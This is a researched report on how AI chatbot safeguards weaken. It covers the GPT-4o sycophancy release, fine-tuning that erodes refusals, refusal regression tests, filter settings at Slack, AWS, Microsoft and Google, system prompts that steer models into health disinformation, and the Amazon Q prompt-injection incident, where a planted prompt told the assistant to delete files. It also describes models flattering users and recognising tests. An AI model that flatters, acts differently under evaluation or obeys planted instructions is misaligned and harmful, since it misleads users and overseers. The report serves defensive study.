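Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight $w = 0.8$, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.58. Lowering $w$ to 0.6 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.66 to 0.64, even though the honest answer's lead on the main signal hasn't changed.

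Testing each change separately can miss this. Two changes that each lower $w$ from 0.8 to 0.7 would both pass, because the honest answer still wins at 0.7. Together they would lower it to 0.6 and reverse the result.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The review doesn't estimate how much each change contributed, and it doesn't describe an experiment in which the company retrained the model without each change. xAI, by comparison, says it removed instructions from Grok's prompt to test their effects. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

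OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of training, whereas the later review says OpenAI added a signal based on them. Willison (2025), commenting on the review, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them differently in earlier updates, but it doesn't explain why its two accounts differ.

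### The decision to release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which give a model fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and conversation. The results generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

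The update had good test results, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it and later called that decision "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the experts.

The trial was a particularly poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had also trained the updated model on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, their ratings will make the model more flattering in training and then make it look better in the trial. The offline tests did not share this bias, but none of them measured sycophancy.

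### Prompt edit and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then spent two days monitoring how people used the new version, so most of the monitoring took place after the update had reached everyone. According to the company's first statement, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

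The prompt edit could only partly fix the problem. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. Besides being able to edit the prompt quickly, an operator should therefore keep the old model ready to run until the new one has proved reliable.

### The reforms and later releases

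OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- let volunteers try some updates early
- give more weight to hands-on testing by staff
- improve its offline tests and user trials, and check more closely whether models follow its rulebook
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

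In August 2025, OpenAI published results from the sycophancy test, on which lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and gpt-5-main, its successor in ChatGPT, scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the test used the same scoring method, GPT-5 had been trained partly to do well on it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, also raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will in time produce flattery that people don't notice.

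After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI made the model's personality warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces the announcement, in which the company said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This was close to what OpenAI had promised, since the company announced a small change and said how it had tested it.

Later public reports contain less about sycophancy. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) have no heading for it, though the company may still run the test without publishing the result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) accompanied new test sets, including one for emotional reliance, a related problem. The company published the addendum on 27 October, more than three weeks after releasing the update it covers.

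The evidence on blocking releases is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. But in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it was replacing in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate the difference.

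In 2025 the company had committed to blocking releases on signals like this even if user trials looked good. The 2026 trial was better evidence than the one in April 2025 because it measured bad replies as well as whether people liked the model, but the company still let it outweigh a failed test.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

An operator can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach a chatbot a company's style. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken refusals even when the examples were harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several studies that followed, including one in which training on school maths problems made the model Llama-2-7b-chat less safe.

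In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each on ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful requests or refusals. They then gave each model the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a public test set, and had another model judge whether each answer was unsafe.

The table shows the share of unsafe answers. "Full" training can change all the model's weights, while "limited" training uses a method called LoRA to restrict how far they can change. Before the experiment, the versions with added refusals had been trained on about 10,000 harmful requests with explicit refusals.

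| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | Limited, 100 examples | Limited, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, added refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The versions with added refusals gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning, but most of their answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A perfect score on a refusal test is therefore little evidence that the refusals will survive the next round of training.

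Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, so an operator would probably have noticed a problem. Qwen's score fell only from 74% to 70%, but its unsafe answers became almost nine times as common. An operator who checked only how well Qwen answered ordinary questions could easily have missed this increase.

Guo and colleagues think that fine-tuning leaves the model's information about harmful requests largely intact but disrupts its link to the reply. To examine this, they looked at the scores that the model gives each possible next word as it begins an answer. They compared the best score among words that begin a refusal, the set $\mathcal{R}$, with the best among words that begin a compliant answer, the set $\mathcal{C}$:

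$$m = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the score of word $t$. The model leans towards refusing if $m$ is positive. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose as the request passed through the model's layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher.

The researchers then copied the final layer's internal numbers from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost margin. This is weak evidence that the damage was in the final layer, because that layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, and copying it would restore most of the refusal wherever the damage had occurred.

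The repair experiments support their explanation better. Training on just 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% in models that had received 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for models that had received 5,000. With no additional training, forcing the Llama version with added refusals to begin each reply with words such as "I'm sorry" cut its unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. A model that had lost the underlying information would probably have been harder to repair. If a test reveals the loss, operators can therefore repair it with little effort.

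Limited training protected refusals well with 100 examples but less well with 5,000, especially in Llama. *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise reports that limited training on school maths substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It proposes a defence that fine-tunes models while preserving the internal patterns linked to refusal. Models trained this way kept much more of their safety and were still competitive at maths.

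All these models are far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are equally fragile. OpenAI also includes safety among its reward signals, so these rates don't predict how an update would affect ChatGPT.

Developers' own updates can weaken refusals. gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although it did better on requests for help with crimes. OpenAI judged the sexual content to be of low severity and promised improvements. The new model also did worse in tests of following system instructions when users tried to override them. This could affect any operator that relies only on a prompt to restrict topics.

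### Building a regression test for refusals

A regression test for refusals should include both requests the chatbot must decline and legitimate requests it must still answer. The operator should report the two scores separately, because averaging them can hide a drop in one when the other rises.

The most useful legitimate requests to test are similar to ones the chatbot should refuse. A garden shop's assistant should answer "How can I poison slugs without harming my dog?", but an update might make it refuse because of the word "poison". Each category of refusal needs legitimate test requests like this. For example, a question about the history of explosives could accompany the requests for help with a bomb.

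Some requests call for a partial answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much safe help as it can instead of either complying fully or refusing. Testers therefore can't rely on set refusal phrases. They should mark each answer against a list of requirements, as Liu and colleagues did, and have people check a sample of the automatic marks.

The marking can also create a false alarm. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on requests for hateful content, compared with 0.943 for the previous version. The drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and OpenAI's policies permit such translations. Retraining the model to raise this score would have taught it to refuse legitimate requests.

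OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests on the model without the product's filters, so that a good filter can't hide a weaker model. Operators should do the same where they can, but they should also run the tests on the complete chatbot, with its real system prompt and settings, because that is what customers will use. Some tests should be long conversations, since refusals can fail after several messages.

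The operator should decide before the test what result will stop a release and who can stop it. It also needs a rule for results that can't be expressed as numbers. In April 2025, OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh its experts' unease against good scores.

### How many prompts a test needs

If an update lowers the share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses from 99% to 97%, the share it answers triples, from 1% to 3%. In a test of 100 harmful prompts, the operator would expect one failure before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

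Two choices determine how many prompts the test needs. A 5% significance level means that the test will raise a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. A power of 80% means that it will detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the refusal rates before and after the update, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

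independent prompts. The values of $z$ come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. The calculation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0099 + 0.0291)}{0.02^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.039}{0.0004} \approx 765,$$

or about 770 prompts per version. The operator would expect about 8 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one. Detecting an equal fall in correct answers to legitimate requests would take another 770 of those.

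Rare failures need far larger tests. In each row of the table below, the update triples the rate of harmful answers.

| Correct refusals before | Correct refusals after | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | about 770 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | about 7,800 |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | about 78,000 |

When a failure is ten times rarer, a test needs about ten times as many prompts to produce enough failures to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. By the same formula, detecting that rise would take about 235,000 replies per version.

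The prompts must also be independent. If an operator writes 77 requests and rewords each one ten times, the test has 770 prompts but provides much less information than 770 separate requests, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. Running the same prompts on both versions can help, because the operator can then compare the versions using only the prompts on which they differ. In the best case, where the update fixes no old failures, a test of about 390 prompts is enough.

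Testing many categories also increases the risk of false alarms. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of comparisons. At that level, testing ten categories would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. A loose threshold makes sense for deciding what to investigate, but a significant result should be retested on new prompts before anyone treats it as established.

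### Why a familiar test set can mislead

A test becomes less useful as developers improve their models against it. Recent models scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's older test of disallowed content, and the company said the test no longer gave a useful signal. Two versions of a model can both score 99.9% on such a test and still differ considerably on requests it doesn't include. If the test prompts, or close copies of them, enter the training data, the score can rise while refusals of other requests get worse.

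OpenAI's harder replacement draws on conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers, so it concentrates on old weaknesses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked how well tests built from such prompts predicted changes in real use. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the tests predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about the rate expected by chance.

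Their alternative starts with past conversations from real users. The software removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and grades it. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, though OpenAI's researchers developed and tested it themselves. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate overall. Replaying conversations was most useful where a rate changed substantially.

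Some models can also recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests, 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of the replayed ones. A model that behaves better when a conversation looks like a test will get a misleadingly good score.

Replaying past conversations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so testing for rare, severe failures still requires prompts written to provoke them. A new operator has no past conversations to replay, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, still gave informative, though rougher, estimates.

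Operators can keep a fixed test useful for longer by withholding some prompts from anyone who trains or configures the chatbot, and by regularly replacing a share of them. Whenever the prompts or the scoring change, operators should run both the old and new versions of the chatbot on the new test. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that changes of method make many of OpenAI's scores incomparable with those in earlier reports. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by running older models on the current tests. An operator can do the same only while it still has access to the old version.

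## Customer settings and instructions that weaken safeguards

An operator can weaken a safeguard by choosing a looser filter setting or rewriting the system prompt, without any update from the developer. Developers deliberately allow both, because a filter that suits a school would be too strict for a hospital. But careless or dishonest administrators have the same permissions.

### Slack's three filter settings

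Slack, the workplace messaging service, lets each customer's administrators choose one of three content safety filters for its AI assistant Slackbot, AI answers in search, and the tool that builds automated workflows from a description.

| Setting | What Slack intends it to block |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Everything in Default, plus profiling of particular employees, such as questions about their performance or protected characteristics |
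| Default | Attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity |
| None | Nothing beyond Slack's other safeguards |

Workspace owners and administrators can change the setting on the Free, Pro and Business+ plans, while on the enterprise plans this is up to the owners and administrators of the whole organisation. In the documented procedure, one of them clicks "Save" and no second approval is needed.

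With the filter set to None, Slack still adds safety instructions to each prompt, filters links that could lead to phishing sites and checks the format of answers. The model's training may also lead Slackbot to refuse to write hate speech.

Slack suggests loosening the filter if it blocks legitimate work, such as questions about company policy or searches for security information. However, the three settings don't let customers adjust filtering separately for very different subjects. If Default keeps blocking a security team's searches, the only looser setting is None, which also stops filtering hate speech and sexual content.

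### Finer controls in cloud services

Companies often build their own chatbots on a cloud service such as Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Bedrock. Both let customers adjust the filtering for each kind of harmful content separately.

Bedrock also has a setting for topic restrictions. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies. The bank describes these topics, and Bedrock compares users' messages and the model's answers with the descriptions. A list of denied topics is narrower than an instruction to discuss only banking, because the filter would let through a request for a Python program unless the bank had also listed programming.

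Microsoft sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each by severity as safe, low, medium or high. AWS instead uses the filter's confidence that content belongs to a harmful category, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A mild but unmistakable insult could therefore pass Microsoft's filter but not AWS's.

The setting name "High" can confuse anyone who uses both services, because it is the strictest filter level at AWS but the loosest short of off at Microsoft. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists the levels of filtration as None, Low, Medium and High. The table in Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* shows that High blocks only high-severity content, whereas the default also blocks medium-severity content.

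Microsoft's current overview correctly explains what each filter level flags but labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which is the wrong way round. The setup guide makes the same mistake. Under the heading "Start restrictive, then relax", it advises customers to start with higher severity thresholds and then lower them. An administrator who follows either page could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it, and the change log would show an authorised edit.

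The two services also differ on turning filters off. AWS lists None as an ordinary option. Microsoft lets every customer adjust the thresholds but requires approval to turn filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" may apply for approval, and customers cannot currently obtain that status.

### Which safeguards a customer may loosen

A supplier that lets customers loosen a safeguard relies on them to know their users, and they often do. A sexual health clinic needs answers that a general filter for sexual content might block, and a security analyst needs to discuss malicious software. A reply on Microsoft's support forum advised an organisation whose filters were blocking clinical transcripts to request modified filters, with examples of the blocked phrases and evidence of its privacy and access controls. A forum reply is a weak source for Microsoft's policy, but the problem it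 describes is plausible.

The case for a safeguard that customers can't remove is strongest where hardly any customer has a good reason to remove it and the harm would fall on outsiders, as with instructions for weapons. The case is weaker for a rule about employees' performance, because it mainly affects the customer's own staff, and companies and countries differ on what an employer may ask.

Fixed safeguards also have a drawback, because customers cannot correct them when they are wrong. If a filter wrongly blocks a hospital's questions about overdoses, the hospital must either wait for the supplier to change it or find another supplier.

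Microsoft's approval requirement is a compromise. At most customers, a rogue administrator can raise a threshold to High but can't turn the filter off without Microsoft's approval. Once a company is approved, anyone there with the right role can turn it off, whatever reason the company gave when it applied. Approving one team would be less risky than approving a whole company.

Foundry customers can limit where a looser filter applies by assigning different filters to different chatbots. A hospital could give its emergency staff a separate chatbot with a looser filter for self-harm, without changing the filter on its public chatbot.

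### Five models instructed to give false health answers

Settings affect the layers around the model, but an operator can also write the system prompt. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's own training limits what that prompt can achieve. They used system prompts, supplied through the developers' programming interfaces, to instruct five models to answer health questions falsely.

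The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* lists the ten questions, including whether vaccines are safe, what spreads HIV and whether garlic works better than antibiotics. The researchers asked each model every question twice and classified each answer as disinformation or not. The abstract does not give the criteria.

| Model | Answers that were disinformation |
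|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision | 20 of 20 |
| Grok Beta | 20 of 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 of 20 |

Twenty answers per model are enough to distinguish Claude from the others but not to measure its rate precisely. If the answers were independent, Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, and each other model's rate would be at least about 84%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 20 answers came from only ten questions.

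The researchers also built a prototype in OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can share customised versions of ChatGPT. They found that some tools already in the store were giving out health disinformation, according to the University of South Australia (2025), where several of the researchers work. Ashley Hopkins, the senior author, stressed in Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) that the results don't reflect how the models normally behave.

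Claude's partial resistance shows that training can make a model refuse some of an operator's instructions, and the team takes it as proof that effective safeguards are possible. But a chatbot that gives false medical answers 40% of the time is still dangerous. The experiment also had no legitimate instructions for comparison, so a model that refused every unusual request from an operator would have scored perfectly, even though it would be useless for tasks such as running a quiz that teaches nurses to spot false claims.

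### Evidence on newer models

All five models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat on newer ones. The closest study, by much the same team, is *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), which tested six public chatbots in November 2025 by asking them for false health claims. The researchers sent the requests as ordinary users, so the study measures how well the products resist users' requests, not operators' instructions.

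The team sent each chatbot 30 direct requests and 60 indirect ones. Two reviewers marked the answers independently and never disagreed. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented a false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

| Chatbot and model | Direct requests that produced disinformation | Indirect requests that did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
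| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

Microsoft's Copilot produced disinformation in two-thirds of its answers, while ChatGPT, which used a closely related OpenAI model, produced none. The small difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may explain part of this gap. The instructions and filters around the model are another likely cause. Copilot had refused every direct request in the team's 2023 test, when it ran on GPT-4, so its safeguards had weakened over two years of updates.

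A model that refuses users may still obey operators, because it is trained to prioritize the system prompt over user messages. GPT-5.1's perfect score therefore doesn't show how it would have done in the 2025 experiment. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 also showed that newer models don't always resist an operator's harmful instructions better than older ones.

### What an operator's insider could do

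If a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on another company's model, an employee who can edit the system prompt has the same control over the model as the researchers had. The people who edited Grok's prompt in 2025 apparently worked for its developer, but the pharmacy employee would need access only to the prompt.

The experiment left out protections that the pharmacy might have, such as output filters and reviews of edits. Many common filters would miss a polite claim that garlic can replace antibiotics, because they look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft and AWS also offer grounding checks, which compare an answer with documents the operator supplies. These could catch the claim, provided the insider can't edit the documents or switch off the check.

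Regular test questions would quickly reveal an instruction to lie about everything. Even if the chatbot followed it only 40% of the time, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, the chance that it would answer ten independent questions correctly is

$$(1 - 0.4)^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or less than 1%. A more careful insider would change the answers about a single medicine. Ten general questions would then probably miss the edit, and the experiment doesn't show whether models resist such a narrow instruction better or worse than a general one.

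Since the developer's training against severe harm mostly stays in place, the pharmacy's greatest exposure is to false or one-sided answers on ordinary subjects.

### A minimum that customers cannot lower

A large company may have hundreds of chatbots, each with its own administrator. A company-wide minimum filter protects against a bad choice by any one administrator, but only if the minimum still applies when settings conflict.

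AWS applies every filter that covers a request. Let $s$ be the strictness of one control, such as the filter for violence. The strictness that takes effect is

$$s = \max(s_{\text{organisation}},\; s_{\text{account}},\; s_{\text{request}}).$$

An employee who controls only the request can make the filter stricter but not looser. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) also instructs the customer to create a fixed version of the filter, which lower-level accounts cannot modify. AWS blocks deletion of that version while it is in force.

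In Foundry, by contrast, a filter assigned to an agent (a chatbot that can also use tools) completely replaces the filter on its underlying model, and a single request can specify another of the customer's filters. A programmer who can edit the application code could therefore send every request through the customer's loosest filter while the model's settings look unchanged. Anyone auditing a Foundry chatbot has to check which filter each request used.

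The table compares the minimums that three cloud services offer. Google's is part of Model Armor, its filtering service.

| Service | What happens if one team chooses a weaker filter | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The organisation's stricter filter still applies | Administrators can exempt particular models or let applications mark which text to check |
| Google | Model Armor rejects new or edited filter templates below the minimum | A project can replace or disable the minimum it inherits |
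| Microsoft | A compliance page reports a violation | The weaker filter stays in use until somebody corrects it |

Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes a minimum, or "floor", that a project administrator with the right role can remove by selecting "Disable". The floor can restrain people only if the company does not give them that role. Microsoft's version appears to be a reporting tool, since the Microsoft policy list gives its possible effects as "Audit" and "Disabled".

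AWS has the strongest rule of the three, but its instructions contain an error. AWS tells administrators to ignore the tags that applications use to mark text for checking, because an application could otherwise leave some of its input unchecked, yet the sample policy below that advice honours the tags. AWS has since released the feature for general use, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends checking everything as the safer default.

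### Roles, exceptions and records

Minimum filter settings should be set by someone other than the person who runs a chatbot under them. Google has a separate administrator role for its minimums, called floor settings. Microsoft requires the Owner or Resource Policy Contributor role on the customer's account to create a minimum-filter policy in Foundry, whereas a Foundry Account Owner can edit individual filters. This separation doesn't help if a company gives one person both roles.

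Exceptions to minimum safeguards weaken them gradually, as the exceptions accumulate. Microsoft suggests exceptions for test systems and for older chatbots that can't meet new requirements, but its steps for adding one don't include an end date. Suppose a company grants two exceptions a month and each is needed for one month. After a year without expiry dates, 24 exceptions are in force and about 22 are no longer needed. If each exception expired after a month unless renewed, only about two would be in force.

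An alert should go within minutes to someone who can't change the setting, because a weekly summary would leave a weakened filter in place for days. The most useful alerts cover any loosening of a filter, any new exception and any change to the alert itself. Alerting on every edit would bury these among routine changes.

The change log should record the old and new values, who made the change, who approved it, the reason and any expiry date. A log of conversations can't replace it. Model Armor, for example, can record prompts, answers and what its filters detected, but administrators turn this recording on or off on the same page as the filters, so someone who loosens a filter could also stop the recording. The company should keep the change log where the chatbot's administrators can read it but not edit it.

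### Lockdown Mode disables functions instead of filtering

Filters and trained refusals depend on a model's judgement. Application code can enforce some restrictions without that judgement by removing the function that would cause the harm. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does this to prevent leaks of private data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

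Lockdown Mode protects against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that ChatGPT will read. The instructions might tell the model to send a user's data to the outsider's website. The mode lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, so it cannot send the data out through its browser even if it tries to follow the hidden instructions. The mode also disables Deep Research, which produces long reports from web sources, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user.

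Disabling these functions doesn't stop the hidden text from distorting an answer, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page. Data could still leave through connected apps, which administrators choose in managed workspaces. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. In managed workspaces, administrators assign it as a role. As with AWS's filters, the stricter setting prevails, so the role's limits hold even if another of the member's roles allows a function that Lockdown Mode disables. To restore the function, a workspace owner must remove the member from the Lockdown role.

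This approach suits restrictions on actions, such as browsing or issuing refunds. It is harder to apply to topics, because a chatbot uses the same function to write about garden tools and antibiotics. The closest equivalent is Tessa's original design, which had no function for writing new replies.

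## Amazon Q, July 2025: a stolen credential reaches a public release

In July 2025, an intruder added instructions for deleting users' files to an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that helps people write software. The release was an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

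The planted text did not change the assistant's topic restrictions or refusal policy. But companies often release a chatbot's system prompt and filter settings the same way they release its code, so an intruder could also remove a refusal rule. An employee with access to the code could do the same without stealing a credential.

### How the text entered version 1.84.0

Amazon keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. CodeBuild, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, can automatically turn the proposed code into a working package and test it.

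Building a proposal runs its code, even if nobody has reviewed it yet. In *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*, AWS (2025) explains that a stranger's proposal could therefore copy, from the build service's memory, the token (a digital key) that the service used to reach the repository. The intruder took the extension's token this way. CodeBuild needed only to read the code, but this token also allowed changes to it. In *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code*, AWS (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped" and says the release automatically included the intruder's code.

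Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the intrusion through GitHub's public records. The intruder put the destructive text in a file that looked like a backup, then changed the packaging script to fetch this file and add it to the extension. The script did this only for public releases, so test builds looked normal. The intruder also gave the script change the same description as another programmer's harmless change.

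The times below are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The intruder adds the destructive text |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The intruder changes the packaging script |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon reverses the change to the script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media reports the incident |
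| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its bulletin |

### Why it failed and how AWS responded

The planted code ran when a user started the extension, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a public record of the vulnerability. It tried to pass the destructive text to the assistant's command-line tool, with an instruction to act without the user's confirmation, but the call failed because of a syntax error.

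The planted code started but never got the assistant to follow the prompt. This may be why the reports seem to conflict. AWS says the malicious code did not execute, while The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* says the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines.

AWS revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It told customers to remove any remaining copies of 1.84.0 and published that version's hash so they could identify them. In an early version of its bulletin, quoted by SC Media, AWS wrote that somebody had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification". In the version updated on 25 July, AWS stated plainly that it had distributed malicious code.

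AWS released the corrected version more than four days before the public learned why customers needed it, so anyone still using 1.84.0 during that time had no warning to remove it. The Information reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that AWS had not explained the delay on the record.

AWS also said that the incident affected no customer resources. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, objected that the planted text included an instruction for the assistant to log its deletions on the user's own machine, where Amazon couldn't see them. He is right that AWS could not inspect every machine, but the company's claim rests mainly on the syntax error, which kept the code from calling the assistant and so from making it delete anything.

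### The intruder's claims and the conflicting dates

The intruder spoke to 404 Media, which first reported the incident in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The intruder claimed to have opened a pull request in late June from an account with no special access and to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter". They also claimed to have deliberately made the deletion instructions defective, as a warning about Amazon's security.

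Zenity Labs found no June activity in the repository from the account that planted the text. The intruder could have used another account, so this doesn't disprove the claim. If they did open a pull request, "silver platter" may be a boast about the method AWS describes, in which proposing a change was enough to obtain the token. AWS has not published anything that shows whether the syntax error was deliberate.

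SC Media dates the pull request to 13 July, when the intruder changed the code. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, and TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* both date version 1.85.0 to 24 July, but GitHub's automatic record, which is better evidence, dates it to 19 July. The same record shows that the faulty version was the latest one for about 31.5 hours, although CyberInsider says at least 48. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* dates AWS's bulletin to 19 July, but AWS's own page gives the evening of 23 July, Pacific time.

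### Credentials, owners and approval

A company can put a control at each step between proposing a change to a safeguard and releasing it. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, lists many such controls. The draft covers settings stored as code, so it applies to a prompt or filter threshold that a company keeps in its repository. Its examples are optional, and NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page lists version 1.1 as final.

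A person or program needs a credential to propose a change. The credential should allow only what the task requires and expire when the task is done. A token that could only read the extension's code would have given the intruder almost nothing, because the code was already public. If the intruder had taken a one-hour token in June, it would have expired long before 13 July, but someone who acted at once could still have used it.

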